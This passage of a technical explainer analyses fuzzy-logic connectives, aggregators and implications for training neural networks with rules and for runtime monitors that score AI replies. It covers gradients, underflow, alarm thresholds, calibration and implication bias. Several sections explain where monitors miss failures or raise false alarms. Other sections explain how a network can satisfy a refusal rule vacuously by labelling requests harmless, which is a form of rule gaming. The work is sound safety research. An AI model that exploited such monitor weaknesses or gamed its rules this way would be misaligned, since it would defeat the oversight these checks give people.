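The minimum always has a gradient, but only for the worst case, so in a batch of a thousand requests, 999 get no signal. The network may even have classified the worst case correctly. Van Krieken and colleagues imagine a raven covered in red paint. A classifier that correctly labels it a raven and not black breaks the rule that ravens are black, so this bird gets the whole signal. As long as it remains the worst case, the rule cannot correct a mistake about any other raven. Using the maximum for "there exists" does less harm, since one true case is enough, though it can reinforce only the most confident candidate. Combining Gödel connectives with an average over cases avoids much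 of the problem, because each case then trains one predicate.

With the product aggregator, the derivative for a case is the product of all the other cases' truth degrees. If there are a hundred cases at 0.9, each derivative is about 0.00003. If they are all at 0.99, it is 0.37. So a training batch with ten times the error can get a signal more than ten thousand times weaker. With a thousand cases at 0.9, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is below the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format. The computer stores it as 0 (underflow), and the gradient is lost.

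### The logarithm of the product

Taking the logarithm solves the product's problem without changing the connective. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the score becomes Σ log xᵢ and its derivative with respect to xᵢ is 1/xᵢ. For the reply with truth degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the derivatives are 1.11, 1.25 and 5. Each is the earlier product derivative divided by 0.144, the truth degree of the whole, so within one conjunction the logarithm changes the length of the step but not its direction.

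Taking the logarithm of the product makes a much larger difference across batches. Each case's derivative no longer depends on the other cases, so a bad batch gets a stronger signal than a good one, and there is no long product to underflow. The maximum stays in the same place because a product is largest where its logarithm is largest.

If xᵢ is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label of example i, then the negative of this sum, −Σ log xᵢ, is the cross-entropy loss. Supervised training with cross-entropy can be read as training on the rule "every example has its correct label", where "for all" is a product and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product.

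When each case is itself a compound rule with truth degree v, the chain rule multiplies every derivative inside that case by 1/v. The logarithm thus sets how much weight each case gets, while the connectives divide that weight among the predicates within the case. (The derivatives of "if-then", which determine whether the antecedent or the consequent changes, raise problems of their own.)

The logarithm is convenient only if "for all" is the outermost operation in the rule. The product version of "there exists" is 1 − Π(1 − xᵢ), and its logarithm doesn't split into a sum, so a program has to guard against underflow in some other way. The derivative of the formula itself with respect to xᵢ is the product of 1 − xⱼ over the other cases. When all the cases are low, training raises them almost equally instead of favouring the most likely one.

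### Generators

The step from a product to a sum of logarithms is an instance of a general construction. Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning*, derive both the connectives and the loss from a single function called a generator. A generator g converts a truth degree into a cost. It decreases as the truth degree rises, and g(1) = 0. To compute "x and y", one adds the two costs, caps the total at g(0), the cost of complete falsehood, and converts the result back:

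T(x, y) = g⁻¹(min{g(0), g(x) + g(y)})

If g(x) = −log x, then g(0) is infinite, so the cap never applies and T is the product. If g(x) = 1 − x, then g(0) = 1 and T is the Łukasiewicz t-norm. The minimum has no generator, because "x and x" equals x in Gödel logic. A generator would therefore have to satisfy g(x) + g(x) = g(x), which would make it zero everywhere.

If g also serves as the loss function, it cancels the g⁻¹ at the end of the formula. The loss for "for all" is then the sum of g over the truth values of the cases, subject to the same cap. This is the sum of negative logarithms under product and the sum of the errors, capped at 1, under Łukasiewicz. Computing the loss this way is numerically safer because the program applies the logarithm only to individual predicates and combines the results with sums, minima and maxima. This works for the t-norm and R-implication, but not for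 the t-conorm.

The flat region in the Łukasiewicz "for all" comes entirely from the cap. Marra and colleagues keep the cap in their general formula, so the generator alone does not remove the flat region. *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms* (Giannini, Marra and colleagues, 2019) omits the cap from the loss for labelled examples. That loss is the sum of errors, Σ (1 − xᵢ), and its derivative with respect to each xᵢ has size 1 however many cases there are. The sum can exceed 1, so it is no longer 1 minus a truth degree, but it is zero for exactly the same outputs as the capped version. Marra and colleagues probably left out the cap in their experiments too. They trained a classifier on about 3,000 scientific papers in six classes, and at the start of training the errors in each class would have summed to hundreds, well inside the flat region of a capped loss.

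Even without the cap, Łukasiewicz gives a weaker signal than product for confidently wrong predictions. A network usually computes a raw score and passes it through a sigmoid to get a truth degree x. The gradient on the raw score is the gradient on x multiplied by the sigmoid's derivative, x(1 − x), which is close to zero when x is close to 0 or 1.

| Loss for one case | Push on x | Push on the raw score | Push on the raw score at x = 0.01 |
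|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x (Łukasiewicz, no cap) | 1 | x(1 − x) | 0.0099 |
| −log x (product) | 1/x | 1 − x | 0.99 |
| 1/x − 1 | 1/x² | (1 − x)/x | 99 |

The logarithm's derivative, 1/x, exactly offsets the flattening of the sigmoid at the low end. The derivative grows without bound as x approaches 0, but the push on the raw score never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of exceptions such as the painted raven. One extreme exception pushes about as hard as ten cases at 0.9.

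The three losses in the table belong to the Schweizer-Sklar family of t-norms, whose generator is (1 − xᵏ)/k. The loss is Łukasiewicz at k = 1, approaches product as k approaches 0, and matches the last row of the table at k = −1. The gradient with respect to x has size xᵏ⁻¹, so lowering k shifts the training signal towards the worst cases. Giannini, Marra and colleagues tested this family and a second one on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and gradient descent with a fixed step size. Cross-entropy learned faster than the sum of errors, as expected from the table, and some other settings learned faster than cross-entropy.

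On the scientific papers, Marra and colleagues found that t-norms with an infinite penalty for falsehood tended to learn faster than those with a finite one. Part of this advantage could come from taking longer steps. The gap narrowed only slightly when they switched from fixed steps to Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Step length seems to explain at most some of the difference, and the stronger weighting of bad cases probably explains much of the rest. Both experiments measured learning on labelled examples, where every case should have a truth degree of 1. They are weaker evidence about rules with exceptions, for which giving the worst cases a lot of weight may be harmful.

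### Generalised means

Another way to remove the flat region is to drop the cut-off at 0 and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. For Łukasiewicz, this gives the average of the truth degrees, which is the p = 1 case of the generalised mean of the errors that Badreddine and colleagues use for "for all". The derivative of this generalised mean with respect to xᵢ is (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ⁻¹ times a factor that is the same for every case. At p = 1 all cases get the same gradient, at p = 2 the gradient is proportional to the error, and for large p nearly all of the gradient goes to the case with the largest error.

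*Complementary Notebook*, a tutorial for the Logic Tensor Networks software, compares aggregators on eight cases with truth degrees of 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The table extends the comparison to other aggregators and shows the derivative for a case at each of four truth degrees.

| Aggregator | Score | Case at 1 | Case at 0.5 | Case at 0.2 | Case at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
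| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Logarithm of the product | −7.4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Average (p = 1) | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Generalised mean, p = 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Generalised mean, p = 4 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Generalised mean, p = 20 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

The worst case gets about a third of the total signal at p = 4 and about four fifths at p = 20, where the aggregator is close to single-passing. *Complementary Notebook* therefore advises against a high p in training, although a high p can be useful for querying a finished model, when the user may want a strict score.

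The sizes of the derivatives also matter when the rule loss is added to a task loss. With a generalised mean, the derivatives sum to at most 1 when p is at least 1, so each case's share shrinks as the number of cases grows. With the logarithm of the product, every case adds at least 1 to the sum. Anyone who switches between the two, or changes the batch size while using the logarithm, has to choose the weight of the rule loss again.

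For "there exists", Badreddine and colleagues apply a generalised mean to the truth degrees, ((1/n) · Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p). With p above 1, the training signal is strongest for the cases that are already closest to true, which are the most likely to satisfy the condition. At p = 1 this is the plain average again, so "for all" and "there exists" become the same function. At any finite p, the formula equals 1 only when every case is fully true, whereas "there exists" ordinarily requires only one true case. If one case in a hundred is fully true and the rest are 0, the score at p = 2 is 0.1. If any of the other 99 are above 0, the loss keeps pushing them up.

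Generalised means can fail numerically when a constraint is perfectly satisfied. If three cases have a truth degree of exactly 1 and p = 4, the formula for the derivative multiplies zero by infinity, and the software returns "not a number" for each case. One such value can spread through the network's parameters and ruin the training run. Badreddine and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each input by 1 − ε, for a very small ε, before computing the mean. The three derivatives in the example are then one third each. The product "and" has a different problem, because its derivatives are all zero when both inputs are exactly 0, so they move its inputs slightly above 0. The adjusted "and" is no longer a t-norm, because combining x with 1 now gives slightly more than x.

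A rule with more than one "for all" can use a different aggregator for each. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends Logic Tensor Networks to data with an internal order, such as the frames of a video. Its main example uses videos in which a handwritten digit gradually appears. The rule is that if the digit is complete in one frame, it must be complete in the next, for all videos and all pairs of consecutive frames. One sample configuration uses the generalised mean of the errors with p = 10 over time, and the generalised mean of the truth degrees with p = 1/5 over videos. The derivative for a predicate is the product of a weight for its video, a weight for its position in time and a derivative within the rule. Within a video, a pair of frames with a truth degree of 0.1 gets about 200 times the weight of a pair with 0.5, but between videos, a score of 0.1 gets less than four times the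 weight of a score of 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the pair of frames that violates the rule most in each video, while still drawing on all the videos.

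## How much can one predicate change a rule's score?

A monitor scores each output of a finished system and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Suppose a reply must meet ten conditions joined by "and", and a classifier gives each condition a truth degree.

| Truth degrees of the ten conditions | Gödel (minimum) | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
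| One at 0.2, nine at 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.126 | 0 |
| All at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| One at 0.6, nine at 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |

The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring condition, so a rule with ten conditions scores 0.2 whether one of them is at 0.2 and the rest are at 1, or all ten are at 0.2. The Łukasiewicz conjunction reaches 0 once the conditions' shortfalls from 1 add up to 1, so ten conditions at 0.9 score the same as ten at 0.2. The product separates those two cases, but it gives about 0.60 both to ten conditions at 0.95 and to one condition at 0.6 with nine at 1.

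### How small doubts accumulate

Under the minimum, a rule scores at least 0.6 only if every condition does, however many there are. Under product, n equal conditions must each reach 0.6^(1/n), which is 0.77 for two conditions, 0.95 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. Łukasiewicz is slightly stricter, at 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. Under both product and Łukasiewicz, the same alarm threshold is therefore stricter for longer rules.

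This problem also arises in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, discuss an AI safety case with the claim that a dangerous function would be out of service within a week. The claim rested on three subclaims, about detecting an attack, revising the safety case and removing the system, with confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives 22%. The Łukasiewicz formula, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100% with a minimum of 0, gives 0. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both calculations, but no longer recommend either for general use because confidence in the top claim always comes out very low. They still consider the product correct for this example, where each step depends on the success of the one before.

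Whether doubts should accumulate depends on what the scores measure. Process reward models, for example, score each step of a mathematical solution. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), taking the product or the minimum is reasonable if each score is the probability that the step is correct. Some of these models instead estimate, at each step, the chance of reaching the right answer. A late score then already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores would count the same doubts repeatedly. For these models, using only the last score worked significantly better than the product or the minimum.

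Engineers who monitor cars and robots mostly use the minimum. They write rules in signal temporal logic, which describes measurements that change over time, and give each predicate a margin instead of a truth degree. If a robot must stay 1 metre from pedestrians and is 3 metres away, the margin is 2. "And" takes the smaller margin, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest over a period. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this the most common version in testing and monitoring. However long the rule is, a positive result means it holds and a negative result means it does not. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same minimum to learned predicates, which check the distance between neural-network representations against a cut-off.

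The minimum can still miss useful information. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) compares a test run whose margin dips from 3 to 1 with another that has an extra dip. The second run seems closer to failure, but its minimum is the same because the extra dip goes no lower. An alternative "and" combines two positive margins x and y as 1/(1/x + 1/y), which gives 0.75 for margins of 1 and 3, and 0.5 for two margins of 1. Applied over time, however, this additive approach can give a higher score to a run with a deeper dip if a long, comfortable stretch outweighs it.

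### Errors in the predicates

Classifiers make errors, and the connective determines how much those errors can change the score. If every truth degree is off by at most e, their minimum is also off by at most e, for any number of conditions. Each measured degree is at least the true minimum minus e, so the measured minimum is too. Swapping the true and measured degrees gives the bound in the other direction.

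For the product of two conditions with true values x and y and measured values x′ and y′, the error is

xy − x′y′ = y(x − x′) + x′(y − y′)

If the truth degrees x and y are each estimated with an error of at most e, giving x′ and y′, the error in their product is at most 2e. This follows from xy − x′y′ = (x − x′)y + x′(y − y′), since y and x′ are at most 1. Each further condition adds at most e, so the bound for n conditions is n·e. The Łukasiewicz conjunction has the same bound because it adds the truth degrees, and replacing a negative result with 0 cannot increase the error. For example, if ten conditions each have a true degree of 0.95 and e = 0.02, the estimated minimum lies between 0.93 and 0.97, the product between 0.48 and 0.74, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction between 0.3 and 0.7.

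Hernandez and Nava note in *Least Sensitive (Most Robust) Fuzzy "Exclusive Or" Operations* that no other t-norm matches the minimum on this measure. T(1, 1) is 1, so if a t-norm never magnifies errors, lowering both inputs from 1 to x can lower the result by at most 1 − x, which means T(x, x) is at least x. It cannot exceed x either, so T(x, x) = x. By the earlier result about repeated inputs, the minimum is the only t-norm with this property.

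*Which Fuzzy Logic Is the Best* (Kreinovich and Nguyen, 2005) points out that the product is the most robust on average. The paper's measure assumes small, independent errors and averages the sum of the squared derivatives over all inputs. For two conditions, this average is 2/3 for product and 1 for both the minimum and Łukasiewicz. With ten conditions, it falls to 0.0005 for product and 0.000003 for Łukasiewicz, because most random inputs give scores at or near 0 that barely change when an input does. The average is therefore a poor guide for a monitor, which usually sees truth degrees near 1. With ten truth degrees around 0.95, the sum of squared derivatives is about 4 for product, 10 for Łukasiewicz and 1 for the minimum.

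The minimum is biased downward because it picks the condition whose error lowers its score the most. If ten conditions each have a true score of 0.95 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the minimum will average about 0.92. With a hundred conditions, it will average about 0.90.

A single badly calibrated predicate can also determine the minimum alone. Suppose one classifier gives 0.6 to every reply, even those that clearly meet its condition, while the other nine conditions are at 0.95. The minimum is then 0.6, and another condition could fall to 0.61 without changing the score. The same fall would lower the product from 0.38 to 0.24. In signal temporal logic, a poor choice of units can have this effect. A speed margin of 0.5 metres per second is numerically smaller than a distance margin of 2 metres, so it sets the minimum even if the distance is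 the greater danger.

An output of exactly 0 is worse, because it makes all three scores 0 regardless of the other conditions. This is a practical concern for models that reason before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were 0 or 1. A mistaken 0 for one condition would then trigger an alarm at any threshold.

For "if-then" rules, the Goguen implication can magnify errors much more than the other implications. In the refusal rule, a request that is almost certainly harmless might have danger d = 0.05 and refusal r = 0.04, which gives a Goguen score of r/d = 0.8. If the classifier gives r = 0.02 instead, the score drops to 0.4, although nothing important has changed. The Kleene-Dienes score stays at 0.95, Reichenbach's stays close to that, and Łukasiewicz's moves from 0.99 to 0.97. A monitor that used Goguen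 would raise many of its alarms on requests where the rule hardly matters.

### What a harmless condition does to the alarm rate

Suppose a rule has five conditions and every reply in a set meets all of them. The classifier scores each condition independently, giving 0.99 nine times in ten and 0.88 otherwise, and an alarm is raised when the rule's score falls below 0.7. With two conditions at 0.88, the rule scores 0.75 under product and 0.73 under Łukasiewicz, so neither raises an alarm. With three, the scores drop to 0.67 and 0.62, and both do. Three or more conditions score 0.88 in 0.9% of replies, which is therefore the false alarm rate under both connectives.

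Adding a sixth condition that every reply meets and that the classifier always scores at 0.9, such as "the reply is in the user's language", lowers the product by 10% and the Łukasiewicz score by 0.1. Two conditions at 0.88 are then enough for an alarm, and the false alarm rate rises to 8.1%, although the replies are the same. The minimum stays at 0.88 or above with or without the sixth condition and never raises an alarm.

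The minimum is less safe if the new condition sometimes falls below the threshold. An alarm on the minimum goes off whenever any condition is below the threshold, so false alarms from different conditions add up. If each of ten conditions causes a false alarm on 1% of replies, the total is 9.6% when the alarms are independent and 10% when no two coincide. *ReAP* (2026), a monitor for robots, goes off if either of its two separately calibrated alarms does, so its false alarm rate can be up to twice that of each alarm. The standard correction is to make each alarm harder to trigger. For monitors with k detectors, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by k and works however the detectors are related. With ten conditions and an overall target of 1%, each condition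 may cause false alarms on only 0.1% of replies.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compared two ways of combining a pair of failure detectors. Raising an alarm when either detector fired caught every failure but produced very frequent false alarms. Raising one only when both fired caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms.

### Weights, thresholds and calibration

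One way to handle long rules is to give minor conditions less weight. Under Łukasiewicz, a weight w multiplies the condition's shortfall, so with w = 0.1 a condition at 0.2 lowers the score by 0.08 instead of 0.8. Under product, the weight becomes an exponent, and the same condition multiplies the score by 0.2^0.1, or about 0.85. A condition at 0 still brings the product to 0, however small its weight.

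If the weights add up to 1, the effect of length disappears, but so can a failure. The plain average of one condition at 0.2 and nine at 0.95 is 0.875, and with ninety-nine at 0.95 it is 0.94. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average only when the subclaims cover separate parts of the risk. For example, if three hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in handling them is 90%, 95% and 80%, overall confidence is 90.5%. An average is less suitable when every condition has to hold at once. (It also rises when a rule does not apply to most of the cases.)

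Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each rule length. If an average truth degree of 0.95 is acceptable, the product threshold for a rule with n conditions could be 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.86 for three conditions, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. The corresponding Łukasiewicz threshold, 1 − 0.05n, reaches 0 at twenty conditions, after which no alarm is possible. A better remedy is to run each rule on replies known to be acceptable and choose the threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate. In the example with the harmless condition, lowering the product threshold from 0.7 to 0.63 would restore the original rate.

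The desired rate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *VX-One*, a study of network intrusion detection (Santillana, 2026), gives the standard formula, which is to raise an alarm when the probability of an attack exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a rule's score is the probability that the rule holds, that would mean raising an alarm when the score is below about 0.91.

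Calibrating each predicate does not make the combined score a calibrated probability. The product of two perfectly calibrated scores can be off by as much as 0.25, because multiplying them doesn't account for how the predicates are related. Santillana therefore compares each score with its own threshold and combines only the yes-or-no results. The errors can also partly cancel. In one test, two scores had average calibration errors of 0.42 and 0.14, while their product had an error of 0.11. The reliable approach is to measure the calibration of the combined score directly.

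Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, show how much this can matter even with the minimum. Their monitor estimates safety margins from images and subtracts an allowance for error, chosen so that the result is a valid lower bound at least 90% of the time. Because minimum and maximum never magnify errors, one calibration can cover every rule built from the same predicates with "and" and "or". But the allowance has to cover the largest of many errors, so it grows with the number of estimates. For a rule requiring that the way ahead had stayed clear, it rose from 0.21 over two time steps to 2.25 over seventeen. Calibrating the network's direct estimate of the minimum over the whole period cut the seventeen-step allowance to 0.56. The way ahead was always clear in these tests. The monitor that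 combined separate estimates certified this 60% of the time, and the one that estimated the minimum directly did so 87% of the time.

Any calibration can fail when the inputs change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity monitor on two AI models. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each model. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 8% of one model's legitimate replies and 36% of the other's. This is a particular risk for long rules under product or Łukasiewicz, because small drops in every predicate combine into a large drop in the score.

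Reporting the lowest truth degree alongside a total avoids much of the ambiguity in the first table. A convenient total is the sum of the shortfalls, without the Łukasiewicz cut-off. If the truth degrees are calibrated probabilities, this sum is the expected number of broken conditions, whether or not the conditions are related. It is 0.5 for ten conditions at 0.95, 1 for ten at 0.9, 1.25 for one at 0.2 and nine at 0.95, and 8 for ten at 0.2. An alarm on the lowest truth degree would catch a single clear failure, and an alarm on the sum would catch many small shortfalls. Each alarm could have a false-alarm limit of 0.5% to keep the overall rate within 1%.

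## How can a rule be satisfied without the behaviour it was meant to produce?

An "if-then" rule holds whenever its antecedent is false. A network can therefore satisfy the refusal rule by giving every request a danger estimate of 0, without refusing anything. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It causes trouble in training because the danger estimate is the output of a network, and gradient descent can lower it. It causes none in ordinary logic, where the facts determine whether a request is dangerous.

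### Two corrections for one violation

Suppose a network scores a request as dangerous to degree d = 0.9 and its reply as a refusal to degree r = 0.05. Training can reduce the violation by raising r, which matches modus ponens (the request is dangerous, so the reply should be a refusal). It can also lower d, which matches modus tollens (the reply is not a refusal, so the request can't have been dangerous). The rule alone gives no reason to prefer either correction.

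Van Krieken and colleagues use the rule "all ravens are black" to discuss the choice between lowering the antecedent and raising the consequent. When a network classifies an object as a raven that is not black, the object may be a black raven or some other non-black thing. (It could also be a black thing that isn't a raven, or one of the rare white ravens.) Most things are neither ravens nor black, so the best guess is usually that the object isn't a raven, and the right correction is then to lower the antecedent. In most data sets, this correction is right far more often than raising the consequent.

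The same imbalance affects the rule's score. If one network labels a thousand objects as black ravens and one as a white raven, and another labels a thousand objects as green leaves and one as a white raven, "All ravens are black" gets the same truth degree for both, even though the second network's only raven breaks the rule. Refusals have the same imbalance, since most requests are harmless and most replies do not refuse.

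### The gradients of the five implications

No implication rises when d rises or falls when r rises, so a rule can only push d down and r up. How hard it pushes each of them follows from the formulas:

- Reichenbach is 1 − d + d·r. Its derivative is d with respect to r, and −(1 − r) with respect to d.
- Kleene-Dienes is the larger of 1 − d and r, so only the larger one gets a signal.
- Łukasiewicz is 1 − d + r below its cap, with slopes of 1 and −1.
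- The Gödel R-implication is r below its cap, and d does not appear in the formula.
- Goguen is r/d below its cap. The derivatives are 1/d and −r/d².

The three R-implications, including Łukasiewicz, have no gradient once r reaches d. The table applies the formulas to a harmless request (d = 0.05, r = 0.02) and to the dangerous request that was not refused (d = 0.9, r = 0.05).

| Implication | Harmless: push up on r | Harmless: push down on d | Dangerous: push up on r | Dangerous: push down on d |
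|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reichenbach | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel R-implication | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | 20 | 8 | 1.11 | 0.06 |

On the harmless request, Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach push almost entirely on the danger estimate, which is the sensible correction. The Gödel R-implication pushes only towards refusing, and Goguen pushes 20 times as hard as Gödel in that direction. Goguen's push on r is 1/d, so it grows as the request becomes less dangerous. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of modus ponens.

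The push towards refusing stops when r reaches 0.05, so this one request would do little damage. But all requests share the network's parameters, so thousands of small pushes can add up. Taking the logarithm makes this worse because, under both the Gödel R-implication and Goguen, the push on the raw refusal score becomes 1 − r whenever d exceeds r, however small d is. A harmless request with r = 0.02 then gets a push of 0.98 towards refusal, as strong as the push for a plainly dangerous request with the same r.

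The ranking reverses on the dangerous request. Goguen and the Gödel R-implication push towards refusal, as the rule's author would want. Kleene-Dienes only lowers the danger estimate d, because 1 − d is 0.1 and r is still smaller. Reichenbach lowers d and raises r, with a slightly stronger push on d.

It is possible to work out where Reichenbach's pushes lead if d and r can move freely in very small steps. At each step d falls at the rate 1 − r, and 1 − r falls at the rate d, so the difference between their squares stays constant:

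d² − (1 − r)² = constant

Starting from d = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the constant is −0.0925. The path ends at d = 0 and r = 0.70, where the rule is fully true because the dangerous request now counts as harmless. If d + r had been above 1 at the start, r would have reached 1 first, but the danger estimate would still have fallen. In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, a network starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" and ends at about 0.33 for "raven" and 1 for "black". The high initial value for "raven" pushes "black" up to 1, but by then the network rates the bird as probably not a raven.

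None of the five implications makes the better correction on both requests. Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach make it on the harmless request, while Goguen and the Gödel R-implication make it on the dangerous one. Łukasiewicz pushes equally on both requests to lower the antecedent and raise the consequent.

### A danger detector that training cannot change

If a separate, frozen classifier supplies d, training cannot lower d, so only the columns for r matter. Reichenbach then behaves well, because its loss, d·(1 − r), pushes for a refusal in proportion to the danger, with a strength of 0.05 for the harmless request and 0.9 for the dangerous one. Łukasiewicz and the Gödel R-implication then have the same gradient, and both push r up to d and no further. Goguen still pushes hardest where the danger is lowest.

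With Kleene-Dienes, the network learns nothing from a clear violation such as d = 0.9 and r = 0.05, because the entire training signal goes to d, which can't change. The network would start to learn only if something else raised r above 0.1.

Freezing the detector prevents training from correcting its mistakes. If the detector gives a harmless request d = 0.7, d should be lowered, but the only correction available is for the model to refuse. Freezing also doesn't prevent a model from avoiding rules whose antecedent concerns its own output. A model can satisfy "if the reply gives medical advice, it recommends seeing a doctor" by giving no medical advice, without any change to the detector.

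### Implication bias

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls the tendency of training to satisfy rules by negating their antecedents "implication bias". A loss has this bias if, for every antecedent value x in some interval just above 0, there is a consequent value at which the implication's derivative with respect to x is negative. The Reichenbach, Łukasiewicz, Kleene-Dienes and Goguen implications all meet this definition. The Gödel R-implication does not, because its derivative with respect to the antecedent is zero. The definition is a weak test because it identifies downward pressure on the antecedent without measuring how large that pressure is or how often it is wrong.

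Their case study uses points in four clusters. Each point has a colour and a shape, and the two always go together: blue points are circles, green ones squares, red ones triangles and grey ones stars. A small network predicts both properties. It gets labels for the shapes but not the colours, along with a single rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue", scored with the Reichenbach implication. The network initially predicts the colours correctly, but after training with the rule, it no longer labels any point blue.

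Most points are neither blue nor circular. Each has a small loss, but under Reichenbach it pushes the antecedent down at nearly full strength, just as the harmless request does. Because the points share parameters, the combined push also lowers the antecedent for the blue circles. In one run the network even misclassified labelled shapes, which He and colleagues attribute to the rule loss overriding the task loss.

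The rule "if blue, then circle" can only lower the truth value of "blue", and there are no colour labels to counteract this. A network that labels nothing blue fits the shape labels and the rule perfectly. Any implication whose truth value falls as its antecedent's rises would permit this solution, but a few labelled blue points would rule it out.

Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss (RILL), the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, keeps the same implication but changes how much each case counts. It has three versions. One ignores every case whose loss is below a threshold, one squares all the losses, and one squares only the losses below the threshold. Squaring multiplies a case's gradient by twice its loss, so it is closely related to the generalised mean with p = 2.

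In the running example, with a loss of 1 minus the Reichenbach score, the harmless request has a loss of 0.049 and the dangerous one 0.855. Before squaring, both push the danger estimate d down about equally hard. Squaring the loss makes the dangerous request's push about 17 times as strong as the harmless one's, but that may still be too little if there are 99 such harmless requests for every dangerous one. The harmless requests' combined push on d falls from 97 to 9.5, while the dangerous request's push towards refusal is 1.5. Ignoring losses below 0.1 would remove the harmless requests altogether. But none of these versions changes the balance between the pushes on d and r within a single request, so the dangerous request still pushes d down slightly harder than it pushes the refusal value r up.

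The main experiment used sums such as 1 + 5 = 06, written in images. Each of the 100 rules covered one pair of digits. For example, if the first image is a 5 and the second a 2, then the third is a 0 and the fourth a 7. The hardest version replaced the digits with ten classes of photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set.

| Loss | Accuracy with 8 labels per class | Accuracy with 1 label per class |
|---|---|---|
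| Reichenbach | 19% | 19% |
| Semantic loss | 73% | 68% |
| RILL, squared | 85% | 86% |
| RILL, squared below the threshold | 81% | 83% |
| RILL, threshold only | 85% | 86% |

Accuracy with plain Reichenbach was 19% and didn't improve with eight times as many labels, which suggests that training collapsed. The rule loss may have been too strong, but weakening it is probably not the main reason the correction helped. He and colleagues gave the rule loss the same weight, 0.7, with and without their correction, and squaring makes it smaller overall. But the version that only applies a threshold averages over fewer and larger losses, and it did just as well. The advantage was also clearest when they deleted up to 60 of the 100 rules.

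On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones, rules of the form "if shark, then fish" improved accuracy only slightly at best. With ten labels per class, accuracy was 45.2% without rules, 44.5% with Reichenbach and 45.6% with the best version of RILL. With one label per class, the figures were 23.0%, 22.9% and 23.6%. Knowing that an image shows a fish does not identify the kind of fish, so these rules added little information. According to He and colleagues, implication bias may not matter when the rules are complete, labels are plentiful and the training method is robust.

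### Sigmoidal implications

Another way to weaken the push from irrelevant cases is to reshape the implication itself. Van Krieken and colleagues pass the truth degree I of an ordinary implication through an S-shaped curve and rescale the result so that 0 and 1 stay where they are. In its simplest form, the sigmoidal implication is

((1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s · (I − ½)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and s sets the steepness. When s is close to 0 the curve is almost a straight line and the implication barely changes. A larger s flattens the curve near 0 and 1 and makes it steeper in the middle.

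With sigmoidal Reichenbach at s = 9, the slope of the curve is 0.15 at the harmless request's score of 0.951, so both of that request's pushes shrink to about a seventh of their size. The slope is also small at the dangerous request's score of 0.145, but a logarithmic loss compensates by dividing by the truth degree. With that loss, the dangerous request gets about 7 times the weight of the harmless one under plain Reichenbach and about 78 times under the sigmoidal version.

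Like squaring the loss, the sigmoid curve multiplies the gradients on d and r by the same factor, so it does not change which correction a given case favours. It also never changes the sign of a gradient, so He and colleagues find that sigmoidal implications still meet their definition of implication bias.

### Are antecedent corrections a mistake?

Most objects are not ravens, so lowering the truth value of "raven" is usually correct. Van Krieken and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the antecedent's gradient, and removing it can reduce accuracy. In their digit experiments, accuracy was 96.0% with Łukasiewicz and 90.5% with the Gödel R-implication, which has the same gradient for the consequent but none for the antecedent. If the rule can't lower the antecedent, then whenever the model mistakes an object for a raven, the rule pushes its prediction towards "black".

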